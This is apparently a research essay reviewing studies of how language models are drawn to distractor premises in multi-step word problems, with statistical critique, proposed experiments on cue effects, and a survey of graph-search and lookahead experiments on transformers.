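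Leaving out the first step is a limitation, since surface features may strongly influence how a solution begins. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined reasoning models trained on the output of larger ones and found that their choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant features of the wording, not with the structure of the problem. Whether a model was made to begin with "Let" or "To" could change the length, structure and accuracy of what followed. These findings concern the choice of a strategy rather than a premise, but recording only three middle steps would miss this kind of early decision.

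Aoki and colleagues found that r was typically above 0.5 and was higher when more steps remained. The decline in r as the models approached the answer was clearest in PaLM2 and GPT-4. The researchers conclude that the models can track only a limited number of future steps and fall back on heuristics when the answer is too far away. The decline could have other causes, because each step towards the answer also lengthens the correct solution in the prompt.

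GPT-4's decline contrasts with the earlier experiment, where it almost never used the distractor in four-step problems. Those problems had five premises, only one of them a distractor. The new ones have at least 11 distractors, so the earlier result is probably weak evidence of how GPT-4 chooses when there are many.

Three points can't show whether r falls steadily or drops at one particular step. Three values in random order would fall from left to right one time in six, so a single falling curve would be weak evidence if the points were noisy. But each point can be based on up to 300 choices, so a large drop would be hard to attribute to chance. What r measures is a bigger problem than the small number of points.

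### Choices that r leaves out

The ratio includes only choices of the correct premise or the distractor for that step. The table gives invented counts for two models with the same r.

| Choice at one step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 150 | 30 |
| Correct premise | 120 | 24 |
| Anything else | 30 | 246 |
| r | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Model A usually takes one of the two premises under study, while Model B hardly ever does. The margin of error for r is also larger for Model B, at about ±0.13 compared with ±0.06 for Model A.

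The "anything else" category is important for the name cue because it can include choices that also follow the heuristic. At step 2 of the example, four sentences contain Judy's name, one each about her mother, her father, her son and Judy herself. Only the sentence about her mother counts as the distractor for this step. A model that picked at random among the four would choose the distractor a quarter of the time and never choose the correct premise, so r would be 1. The other three quarters of its choices would also follow the heuristic, but r would leave them out.

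The ratio r can fall even if the model takes the distractor just as often. Suppose it takes the distractor 60 times out of 300 both far from the answer and near it. Far from the answer, it makes 40 correct choices and 200 others, so r is 60 / 100 = 0.6. Near the answer, it makes 140 correct choices and 100 others, so r is 60 / 200 = 0.3. The ratio halves only because the model makes fewer other mistakes and more correct choices. Publishing the counts of distractor, correct and other choices at each step would remove this ambiguity.

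### Eight uncued distractors for each cued one

In a follow-up test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Aoki and colleagues added distractors without a cue until there were eight for every cued one. They recorded how many of 100 choices at each step went to a cued distractor, an uncued distractor and the correct premise.

If the cue had no effect, about one in nine of the chosen distractors (11%) would have it. The actual share was higher. This comparison is better than the one with a chance level of 0.5 because it compares cued and uncued distractors within the same problem. But it is fair only if all eight uncued distractors also mention the person from the previous step. If some don't, a model that simply continues from the last person would favour the cued distractor whether or not it contains Judy's name. Aoki and colleagues don't explicitly say whether all eight do.

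Both models chose correctly more often near the answer, with either cue. They also chose distractors less often there, except for GPT-3.5 with the name cue, where distractor choices did not fall. Since its correct choices still rose, some other kind of choice must have become rarer, as in the invented example with 60 distractor choices at both distances. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the larger number of distractors may have drawn GPT-3.5's attention away from the cued ones. That is possible, but they don't test it, and the exception involves the cue for which their other evidence is best. The follow-up supports the main result for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 it supports only the claim that the model chose correctly more often near the answer.

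### A possible dead end in the template

The filler sentences in each problem could also create a shortcut. If nobody else's number depended on Judy's son, a model could reject him at step 4 for that reason alone, without considering what the question asks. It could even do this by counting how often each name appears. To prevent this, Aoki and colleagues say they added premises to make the names equally frequent.

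The template they print doesn't achieve this, but their worked examples do. The table counts how many other sentences mention each person.

| Step | Person in the correct premise | Person in the distractor, printed template | Person in the distractor, five-step worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the template, no other premise depends on the distractor at step 4, while the correct person appears in two other sentences. In one of the worked examples, the matching distractor is about Victor, and both Dave's and Heidi's numbers depend on his. The template also has 16 premises, compared with 19 in the five-step examples, and its lettered names skip from K to M. Most likely, the printed template is missing a few lines and the actual problems resemble the examples. Confirming which layout the 300 problems used would require checking the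 released code.

If the template is accurate, the last point on each curve is suspect, because a model that prefers frequently mentioned people would do well there even if it ignored the goal. That preference can't explain a decline in r from step 2 to step 3. It should make r rise, because the distractor has fewer mentions than the correct person at step 2 and just as many at step 3.

In both layouts, the lookahead L, the number of rounds a forward search needs to tell which way leads to the goal, equals d at all three steps, falling from 4 to 3 to 2. The experiment therefore can't determine whether r depends on d, the distance to the answer, or on L. Longer dead ends alone wouldn't separate the two, since L can't exceed d. Much shorter dead ends at steps 2 and 3 would lower L without changing d.

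### Teacher forcing and free generation

Teacher forcing makes the steps comparable, which is hard to do when models write freely. For example, a model might face 100 problems, 60 easy and 40 hard. It never errs on the easy ones, and on the hard ones it takes a distractor half the time at every step. If researchers count only solutions that are still on the correct path, 20 out of 100 go wrong at the first fork, or 20%. At the second, 10 of the remaining 80 go wrong, or 12.5%. At the third, 5 of the remaining 70 go wrong, or about 7%. The model seems to improve as it approaches the answer, but only because hard problems have dropped out of the count. With teacher forcing, all 100 problems reach every step, and the error rate stays at 20%.

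The drawback is that teacher forcing removes the model's own earlier mistakes. If a model takes a distractor 10% of the time at each of three steps, and the errors are independent, it avoids distractors at all three steps about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, the model would have to continue from its own detour, which the experiment does not test. Saparov and He found that models often had trouble recovering from such detours.

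*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a newer small open model, by comparing the answer it would give after only its first reasoning step with its final answer. When the early answer was wrong, the final one was more likely to be wrong too. This is a correlation, and a hard problem can cause both errors, although the comparison covers several levels of difficulty. A test that always supplies a correct beginning can't detect this kind of effect.

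Researchers can also cut off a model's own reasoning partway and have the model continue it many times. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) did this for problems with several correct solutions. It cut each response at every tenth of its length, generated 16 continuations from each cut, and measured the share that ended in the same solution as the original. This share grew over much of the reasoning. Around the point where the model first tried out a solution, it jumped by 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B.

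On the apple problems, this method would cut a model's own solution before each step and count how often the continuations take the distractor. Unlike teacher forcing, it would keep the model's detours. But steps would again be hard to compare, because each cut would leave the model in a different situation. Running both methods on the same problems would show how much the model's own mistakes contribute.

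### Newer models

No published study seems to have measured r on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest extension is *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?* (Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues, 2025), which let models write freely and checked which of their calculations were needed for the shortest solution. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, GSM-DC, also scores individual steps. Neither study uses teacher forcing to compare choices at different distances from the answer.

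Opedal and colleagues generated word problems with three groups of distractors, each of which leads to further irrelevant conclusions. The distractors could share the object in the question, the person, or both. Those that shared both were about someone such as "Bernhard's son", much like the name cue of Aoki and colleagues. The table shows the models' efficiency, which is roughly the percentage of their calculations that the shortest solution needs.

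| Distractors share with the question | Llama-3.1-8B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither person nor object | 71.8 | 77.1 | 89.4 |
| The person | 63.0 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| The object | 50.3 | 63.8 | 67.7 |
| The object and part of the person's name | 44.2 | 63.1 | 67.8 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, correctly answered 97.6% of the problems with three groups of distractors. Yet about a third of its calculations were unnecessary when the distractors shared the object. This confirms on a stronger model that correct answers can come with many unnecessary steps.

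The last two rows come close to a matched baseline for the name cue. Both use distractors about the right object, but only those in the last row contain the name from the question. The name lowered Llama's efficiency by 6 points and had almost no effect on QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. So the name effect that Aoki and colleagues found in older models may not occur in reasoning models, at least when the distractors are already about the right object. The measurements for the two reasoning models are rougher, because the program matched only their arithmetic expressions. They also cover whole solutions, so a name effect limited to the early steps could be too small to detect.

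One printed solution shows that unnecessary calculations can cluster at the beginning for a reason other than the name. The question is about parrots, but Llama-3.1-8B first calculated numbers of keys, packets and crayons, starting on the four objects in the order the problem introduces them. It then turned to the parrots and answered correctly. Matching on the word "parrots" would have given the shortest solution here, so a surface cue can also help a model avoid unnecessary calculations. In a preliminary analysis of two models, Opedal and colleagues found that the order of calculations was closer to following one line of reasoning to its end than to advancing all lines in parallel.

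In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) tested models on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems with few possible wrong turns. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 had an efficiency of 94.3% and produced a fully correct proof in 79.6% of cases. After training that used the A\* search algorithm, a small Llama model went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5%, with an efficiency of 97.5%. Wasted steps are therefore not a fixed property of language models, but these problems contain no planted cues. Reasoning models still fail on harder searches. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that when the paths branched, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 at planning proofs began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64.

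Repeating the stepwise experiment on a reasoning model would require a new definition of a choice. Such a model may calculate how many apples Judy's mother has, then discard the number as irrelevant before it writes its answer. Counting the first premise it mentions as its choice would treat this as an error, but counting only the premises in its final solution would miss it.

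## Two explanations of the falling distractor rate, and how to separate them

Aoki and colleagues explain the decline in distractor choices near the answer as a change of strategy. In their account, a model follows cues while the answer is too far away and makes goal-directed choices once the answer is close enough.

The same decline could happen without any change of strategy. Suppose a shared name influences the model's choice of premise equally at every step, but the model can better tell which premise leads to the answer when few steps remain. Nothing offsets the name's influence in the early steps, but this information usually outweighs it near the answer, so the distractor ratio r falls even though the name's influence is constant.

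If models switch completely, a shared name is harmless near the answer, but if its pull is constant, it will still cause mistakes at the last steps whenever the right choice is hard to recognise.

### The two models in numbers

It helps to measure choices in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of taking the distractor divided by the probability of taking the correct premise. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of taking the distractor, +1 means about 73%, and −1 about 27%. The numbers for the two models below are made up for illustration.

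In the fixed-pull model, the log-odds of taking the distractor are b − g(d), where b is the strength of the cue and g(d) is the strength of the language model's information about the goal at distance d. If b is 0.6 and g is 0, 0.6 and 2.0 at distances 4, 3 and 2, the log-odds are 0.6, 0 and −1.4, which correspond to an r of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.20. For a distractor without the cue, b is 0 and g stays the same.

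In the switching model, the language model uses the heuristic with some probability and otherwise picks the correct premise. Suppose that probability is 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25 at the three distances. When the language model uses the heuristic, it takes a cued distractor 81% of the time, but if neither premise has the cue, it chooses at random and takes the distractor 50% of the time. At distance 4, r is therefore 0.80 × 0.81 = 0.65 with the cue and 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 without it.

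| | d = 4 | d = 3 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pull, r with cue | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Switching, r with cue | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Fixed pull, r without cue | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Switching, r without cue | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Fixed pull, cue effect in log-odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Switching, cue effect in log-odds | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With the cue present, the two models give nearly the same r at every distance. More problems of the same kind wouldn't separate them, because one can always choose values of g to match a falling curve, and can do the same with the switching probabilities as long as r stays below 0.81. The models differ when the cue is absent, but the main stepwise experiment has no condition without a cue. Its two sets of problems carry different cues, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other.

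### Why percentage points mislead

One way to measure the cue's effect is to subtract the distractor rate without the cue from the rate with it. At the three distances, the difference is 15, 15 and 8 percentage points in the fixed-pull model, and 25, 19 and 8 in the switching model. The effect shrinks near the answer in both, so a researcher who looked only at percentage points could report a switch in a model that has none.

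This happens because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the general problem with a 100 km drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. The gain therefore depends on the starting speed when measured in minutes, but not when measured in kilometres per hour.

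The problem affects a recent claim much like that of Aoki and colleagues. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested models on sentences with nested clauses. Some were plausible, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Others had the same grammar but an odd meaning, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The gap in accuracy between the two kinds grew with the number of nested clauses, and the researchers conclude that models increasingly rely on meaning instead of grammar as sentences get more complex.

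The table converts some of their results to log-odds. They are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, on the easiest questions.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, % correct | Implausible, % correct | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 1.7 |

From one clause to six, the gap grows tenfold in percentage points but hardly changes in log-odds. From two clauses to six, however, it more than triples even in log-odds, so the change of scale doesn't explain the whole result. The first row is also unreliable, because it comes from only 120 questions of each kind, and 99.2% corresponds to about one wrong answer. With two wrong answers, the log-odds gap would be about 1.0 instead of 1.8. Log-odds avoid the compression near 100%, but they are very sensitive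 to a few errors there.

### Moving the cue

Testing the two explanations requires three versions of each problem at every distance. In the first, the distractor has the cue, as in the original experiment. In the second, neither premise has it. In the third, the correct premise has it; for a question about Judy, for example, the path to the answer would run through Judy's father, and the distractor would be about Carol.

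The third version is useful because a cue can also help the model. A model drawn to Judy's name should do better when the name is on the right premise, while one that has learned to skip relatives should do worse. In the car-wash study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on questions where the hidden requirement applied, but fourth when the score also included questions where it didn't.

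The two models make different predictions for the third version. With a fixed pull, the cue adds 0.6 to the log-odds of whichever premise has it. In the switching model, the heuristic picks the correct premise 81% of the time when that premise has the cue, and the distractor 19%, so at distance 4 the language model picks the distractor in 0.80 × 0.19 = 15% of cases.

| | d = 4 | d = 3 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
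| Fixed pull, r with cue on the correct premise | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Switching, r with cue on the correct premise | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Fixed pull, cue effect in log-odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Switching, cue effect in log-odds | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.05 |

Unlike the fixed-pull model, the switching model predicts that the cue's effect in log-odds shrinks as the answer gets closer, and that at any given distance the effect is larger on the correct premise than on the distractor. If the cue has no effect anywhere, neither model applies, and the fall in r comes only from better information about the goal.

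The problems should also vary in total length, so that the distance to the answer no longer determines how many steps the prompt already contains. With problems of four to eight steps, distance 3 can come after one completed step or after five. This would show whether the choices depend on the steps that remain or on the steps already written.

### How many problems the test needs

Aoki and colleagues used 300 problems for each cue. Suppose the new test also had 300 for each combination of version and distance. In the switching model, the effect of a cued distractor falls from 1.02 at distance 4 to 0.58 at distance 2, a difference of 0.44. Estimating this difference requires four rates, with and without the cue at each distance.

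The squared standard error of a log-odds estimate from n choices is 1 / (n × r × (1 − r)). Before dividing by n, the terms for r = 0.65, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.125 are about 4.4, 4.2, 6.2 and 9.1, which add up to 23.9. Dividing this sum by n = 300 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.28.

The expected difference is about 1.6 times that. Even if the switching model were exactly right, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant change about one time in three. A null result would therefore be weak evidence for a fixed pull. Detecting the change with 80% probability would take about 970 choices per combination, and with 90% probability about 1,300.

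These figures count only choices of the correct premise or its distractor. If the model picked something else a fifth of the time, getting 970 usable choices would take about 1,200 problems. The calculation also treats the four groups as unrelated, but using the same problems with only the names changed would probably reduce the noise.

The version with the cue on the correct premise also helps, because moving the cue from one premise to the other has a larger effect than removing it. In the switching model, the effect of moving the cue falls by 0.70 between distances 4 and 2. The standard error with 300 problems also rises, to 0.37, but about 650 choices per combination are now enough for an 80% chance of detecting this fall. A program generates the problems from a template, so several thousand are feasible.

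### What a shrinking effect would still leave open

The test assumes that log-odds are the right scale, and its result depends on that choice. In the switching model, the rate with a cued distractor is always 1.62 times the rate without the cue (0.81 / 0.50), so the cue's effect is constant when measured as a ratio. In the fixed-pull model, that ratio grows from 1.29 to 1.66 as the answer gets closer. Wagenmakers and colleagues call differences of this kind removable, since a change of scale can make them disappear. But if the cue had a clear effect at distance 4 and none at distance 2, where the model still made mistakes, no rescaling could make the two effects equal.

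There are reasons to prefer log-odds for language models. A model scores each possible next token, and the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their scores, so influences that add to the scores also add in log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) combined two ways of changing a model's behaviour, putting examples in the prompt and directly altering the model's internal state, and found that adding their effects in log-odds predicted the joint result well. That makes a fixed pull a plausible default, but the study didn't test shared names or choices between premises.

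A second difficulty is that r is averaged over problems. Aoki and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable next token. Each problem therefore gives one choice, so r is a share of problems, not the probability of a mistake on any one of them.

Now suppose the name adds 1.45 to the log-odds of choosing the distractor on every problem and at every distance. On some problems the path is so clear that the model never chooses the distractor. On the rest it has no information about the path, so it chooses the distractor 81% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.45. If the unclear problems make up 80%, 60% and 25% of problems at the three distances, the overall rates are exactly those of the switching model. A constant effect in the new test would therefore count against switching, but a shrinking effect could mean either that the model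 switches or that some problems are much easier than others.

Separating these explanations would require measuring the log-odds on each problem, which is possible with open-weight models because researchers can read their token probabilities directly. The log-odds measure how strongly the model favours the distractor, so researchers can check whether the name changes that preference even on problems that the model gets right.

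Li and colleagues obtained their car-wash curves this way, by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" after a fixed piece of text. No model's curve was flat, as it should have been if the need to bring the car had decided the answer. Instead, this requirement shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 in log-odds depending on the model. The curves with and without the requirement correlated at 0.80 or higher for every model in each of three scenarios.

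This is the closest existing evidence for a fixed pull, but a high correlation doesn't by itself show a constant shift. The correlation would be just as high if the need for the car halved the influence of distance. The distance was also in metres, and the models made a single decision without writing any steps. A model could add up its influences in a one-step choice and still change strategy during a long solution.

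### Whether the existing follow-up can decide

The follow-up by Aoki and colleagues compares cued and uncued distractors at every distance, with eight uncued distractors for every cued one. When models chose a distractor, they chose the cued one more than one-ninth of the time, which is evidence that the cue matters. But this result doesn't distinguish a fixed pull from switching, because both explanations predict that this fraction stays the same at every distance.

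In the fixed-pull model, information about the goal makes the correct premise more attractive but doesn't change how attractive the distractors are relative to one another. With b = 0.6, a cued distractor is 1.82 times as attractive as an uncued one, so its share of all distractor choices is 1.82 / (1.82 + 8), or about 19%. In the switching model, the language model takes distractors only while it uses the heuristic, so switching changes how often it takes a distractor but not how those choices are divided among the distractors. The heuristic favours a cued premise by 81 to 19, or 4.26 to 1, which makes the cued distractor's share 4.26 / (4.26 + 8), or about 35%.

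The two percentages differ only because the examples assume cues of different strength, and nobody knows the strength in advance. If the share fell towards 11% near the answer, that would count against both models and suggest that the cue itself has less effect there. The follow-up is too small to detect such a fall. It recorded 100 choices per step. If 30 of them went to distractors, we would expect between five and six cued distractors with a share of 19%, and about three if the cue had no effect.

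### The comparison with human reasoning

Aoki and colleagues took the idea of switching from the psychological observation that people facing a hard problem tend to try a shallow solution first and become more rational when it fails. This idea belongs to dual process theory, a family of views that distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (type 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (type 2). Some of the evidence for the theory is that people judging whether an argument is valid rely more on whether its conclusion is believable when they have to decide quickly.

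The analogy with the stepwise experiment is loose. In the human account, a person changes approach after the first attempt fails. With teacher forcing, every earlier step in the prompt is correct, so the model has no failed attempt to react to. The model also runs through the same layers for each token, whether the answer is four steps away or two, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a person taking more time over the later choices.

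Researchers also dispute which scale to use for the human evidence. People accept believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, and they seem better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. In 2010, Chad Dubé and colleagues argued that this apparent difference in accuracy came from comparing raw acceptance rates. On a scale that accounts for a general readiness to say "valid", believability changed that readiness but not the ability to judge arguments. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that this finding called all existing theories of the effect into question. However, the finding may not always hold. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a 2013 study found that believability also affected accuracy in some conditions, such as with complex arguments and unlimited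 time.

*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) tested whether time pressure makes people stop reasoning step by step or makes each step less reliable. Participants learned which neighbouring lights in a row of five were always in the same state and which were always in opposite states. They then had to predict the state of one light from that of any other, which could take up to four steps. Half of them, 81 people, had five seconds per question.

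If people had abandoned stepwise reasoning under pressure, they should have done nearly as well as before on neighbouring lights and fallen to chance (50%) on all others. If each step had instead become less reliable, accuracy should have dropped at every distance. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the probability of a correct answer after n steps is (1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2, because two errors cancel out. Between one step and four, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% if p = 0.1, and from 70% to 51% if p = 0.3.

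The results looked more like noisier steps than the abandonment of stepwise reasoning that Prystawski and Goodman had expected. Time pressure lowered accuracy even on neighbouring lights, and it reduced the odds of a correct answer slightly more there than on distant ones. That pattern doesn't require two kinds of thinking. In the formula, raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 divides the odds of a correct answer by 3.9 after one step but by only 2.3 after four, because accuracy on distant lights is already close to chance. But answers later than five seconds counted as wrong, which would lower accuracy at every distance even if the reasoning did not change. Prystawski and Goodman also point out that careful reasoning cut short by the deadline could explain the results.

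They then trained small eight-layer language models on the same task and took the prediction at each step from an earlier layer, as a stand-in for having less time. Accuracy fell gradually, and layers 4 and 6 roughly matched the people with and without a time limit, respectively. The researchers chose the layer, so the models did not adjust their own effort. The researchers also fixed the order of the steps, so the models never had to select which fact to use next.

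The experiment shows that a gradual change can produce results one might have expected from a switch, but it can't show how people or models treat a misleading cue, because the task had none. Each light was on half the time, so people had only the connections to go by. Prystawski and Goodman suggest making some lights come on more often than others, which would give people a tempting guess. Varying the number of steps and, independently, whether that guess is right would be the human counterpart of moving Judy's name between the two premises.

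## Path-finding experiments on how far ahead a model can check

Both explanations of the falling distractor rate assume that a model has less information about which premise to choose when the answer is many steps away. Path-finding experiments test this assumption directly. The model receives a graph, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on the path, with no cue like a shared name to guide it.

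### Premises as steps on a path

When each premise derives one new fact from one earlier fact, the premises are arrows in a graph, and choosing a premise is the same task as choosing the next node. The proofs of Saparov and colleagues have this form. Given that Alice is a mammal, a model trying to prove she can shiver has to choose between "Alice has fur" and "Alice is warm-blooded", and only the second leads to shivering. When Saparov and colleagues trained small models on sentences like these instead of pairs of node numbers, training went much the same way. The two tasks are no longer the same when a premise needs two earlier facts, such as "Carol has as many apples as Peggy and Walter together", because a single path can't represent it.

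Many of the experiments use a star graph. The start is at the centre, several branches of equal length lead away from it, and the goal is at the end of one branch. An apple problem with this shape could have three branches:

- Peggy → Walter → Carol → Judy
- Peggy → Dave → Zoe → Frank
- Peggy → Heidi → Victor → Alice

The problem gives Peggy's number and the nine comparisons in random order, and the question is how many apples Judy has. After Peggy, the model must choose Walter, Dave or Heidi. Each of them appears in two comparisons and starts a chain of the same length, and Judy's name appears only in the comparison with Carol, which the model can't use yet. The model therefore can't identify Walter as the right choice by counting mentions, comparing chain lengths or matching names, and a guess is right one time in three. The experiments usually replace the names with random numbers, so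 the labels carry no information either.

A forward search needs three rounds to find Judy, so the lookahead L is 3, as is the distance d. A backward search needs two lookups to reach Walter, since Judy's number depends on Carol's and Carol's depends on Walter's. There are no more forks after Walter. All the difficulty in the star graph is in one choice, whereas the five-step problems of Aoki and colleagues have a fork at each of the three steps they analyse.

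### Why next-token training can fail to teach the search

Language models learn through teacher forcing, predicting each token of a text from the correct tokens before it. When a model learns to predict "Carol" in the path Peggy, Walter, Carol, Judy, it has been given "Walter". It can ignore the question and use the Clever Hans cheat, which is to follow the only arrow that leads on from Walter. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that this works for every node except the first.

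Once the model has learned the cheat, the choice of Walter is the only token that can still train it to search. That token provides little training signal, because the answer improves only when every lookup behind it is right. If a model had ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, only one of the 100,000 combinations would find the right branch, and a combination with four correct lookups would do no better than a guess.

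Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and one Mamba network, which is a different type. Each training set had 200,000 star graphs of one size. The models learned the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size they did about as well as random guessing, which finds the right branch 20% of the time when there are five. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also found that models that write from left to right plateaued at 20%.

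Three further tests support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers ran from the goal back to the start, so that the model could find each next node with a single lookup, even models trained from scratch solved the task. In the third test, filler tokens replaced the part of the answer already given, which made the cheat impossible. Some models solved the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn the training data.

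However, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small models can learn the task on small graphs with standard training if the data is changed slightly, for example by mixing branch lengths or asking for a path to any node on a branch instead of only the last. The models could do this even though the cheat was still available. Frydenlund's explanation is that these changes add easier cases that teach part of the search. None of the methods worked well as the graphs grew.

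In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the models had to match the first node of every branch with its last before giving the path. This requires following each branch but not choosing between branches, yet the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 training runs. They could list the first nodes and the last nodes but couldn't connect them. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is tracing a branch rather than planning, and warns against treating graph search as a substitute for other kinds of search. Nagarajan concedes in a *FAQ* on the original paper that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, unlike those in language.

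It isn't true of the distractor problems either, where the cheat only narrows the choice to the correct premise and its distractor.

### What a transformer could check in principle

A model that fails to learn a search may still have the capacity to carry it out. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) examine both capacity and learning for depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then returns to the last fork and tries another way. They prove that a transformer needs no more than two layers (successive stages of processing) to carry out this search if it writes down every visit to a node, including returns. This two-layer search doesn't look ahead, so it recognises a dead end only after entering it.

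With additional layers, a model can check a path before it moves. In the apple example, suppose the model keeps a record of the people reachable from each person. At first, Walter's record contains only Carol, and Carol's contains only Judy. In the next layer, the model adds to each record the records of the people already in it, so Walter's extends two steps and includes Judy. One more layer extends the records to four steps, and another to eight.

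Ma and Sojoudi show that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can tell whether a neighbour leads to a goal up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps away. The 1 is the step to the neighbour.

| Layers | Distance the transformer can check |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 33 |

This result concerns what a network can compute, not what it learns, since Ma and Sojoudi set the weights by hand. They also let every position in the text attend to every other, including later ones, while models like GPT attend only to what came before. The network's width must grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

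The proof about learning covers only the two-layer search without lookahead. It fixes the first layer and trains part of the second on relabelled copies of a single graph, using an idealised form of training with a carefully chosen starting point. Under these conditions, the model learns to search any directed graph with the same number of nodes. The paper doesn't show that training would produce the doubling.

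If no neighbour passes the check, the hand-built search falls back on the first unvisited neighbour in label order. On a five-step apple problem, a three-layer version would choose by label at distances 4 and 3, then choose correctly at distance 2. Aoki and colleagues attribute the same change of strategy to language models, but here the researchers wrote the fallback into the algorithm. The algorithm shows that a transformer could behave this way, but it isn't evidence that real ones do.

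### How training graphs affect what a model learns

Saparov and colleagues studied what small transformers learn when training examples are practically unlimited. They trained six-layer models on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes to predict the next node on a path to the goal. As in the hand-built construction, every position could attend to every other. The three training sets differed in the shape of their graphs.

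| Training graphs | Lookahead in training | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Mostly 1 or 2 | Low at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in training |
| Star, with varied numbers and lengths of branches | Varied | Reasonable on balanced graphs, lower on random ones |
| Balanced | Evenly spread, up to 20 | Nearly perfect on all three kinds |

Random graphs rarely require search. Most have a short route to the goal, and almost none require a lookahead above 6, so a model can do well in training without learning to look far ahead.

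Star graphs require more search but also have regularities. The start is the only node with no incoming arrow, and every other node has exactly one. A model can learn to rely on these features and then make mistakes on other graphs. For the balanced set, the researchers controlled the lookahead, added a chain of nodes leading into the start, and attached more nodes with varying numbers of connections.

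The comparison supports their conclusion that models need the right training data, but it doesn't isolate the role of shortcuts. Balanced graphs have fewer exploitable features than random ones, but they also include far more examples with large lookaheads. Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure after training on random graphs to the shortage of such examples. A cleaner test would keep the lookaheads the same and remove one shortcut at a time.

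They then altered the trained models' internal connections one by one to see which ones affected the answer. For almost every problem, they found the kind of merging that Ma and Sojoudi later built by hand, in which each node's record of reachable nodes grows from layer to layer. They found no sign of it in an untrained model. So training can produce this algorithm, but only within limits. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, and the learned merges often covered less than they could have.

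The share of successful training runs with eight-layer models fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On 31-node graphs, larger models needed no less training than smaller ones. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, report a similar limit for shortest paths. Their models could handle unfamiliar maps but consistently failed on longer routes, and reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending what the models could do.

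Saparov and colleagues' models trained on star graphs learned to search, but Bachmann and Nagarajan's did not. Several differences could explain this, including how the models read the graph. Frydenlund mainly credits the mixture of graph sizes, because a model that has learned to trace a short branch can trace a longer one by repeating the same operation.

The order of training examples also matters. Villani, Daniels and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* using Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects. In one simple version, each player removes one to three objects per turn, and whoever takes the last one wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. A coarser rule, leaving an even number, allows every winning move but also some losing ones. With 11 objects, for example, it allows both taking three, which leaves eight and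 wins, and taking one, which leaves ten and loses.

Villani and colleagues observed models getting stuck at intermediate rules of this kind during training, and by changing the curriculum they could make a model learn such a rule or avoid it. This is good evidence that a model's heuristics can depend on its training history as well as its size. But a model might acquire the name-overlap heuristic in a different way, because a rule like "leave an even number" is an incomplete version of the right strategy, while name overlap is not a partly finished search.

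### Large models in a single forward pass

The models so far were small, and most were trained only on graphs. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) also gave star graphs to large language models. They wanted to know how many steps a model can check in one forward pass (a single run of the network, which produces one token) without being shown the intermediate steps.

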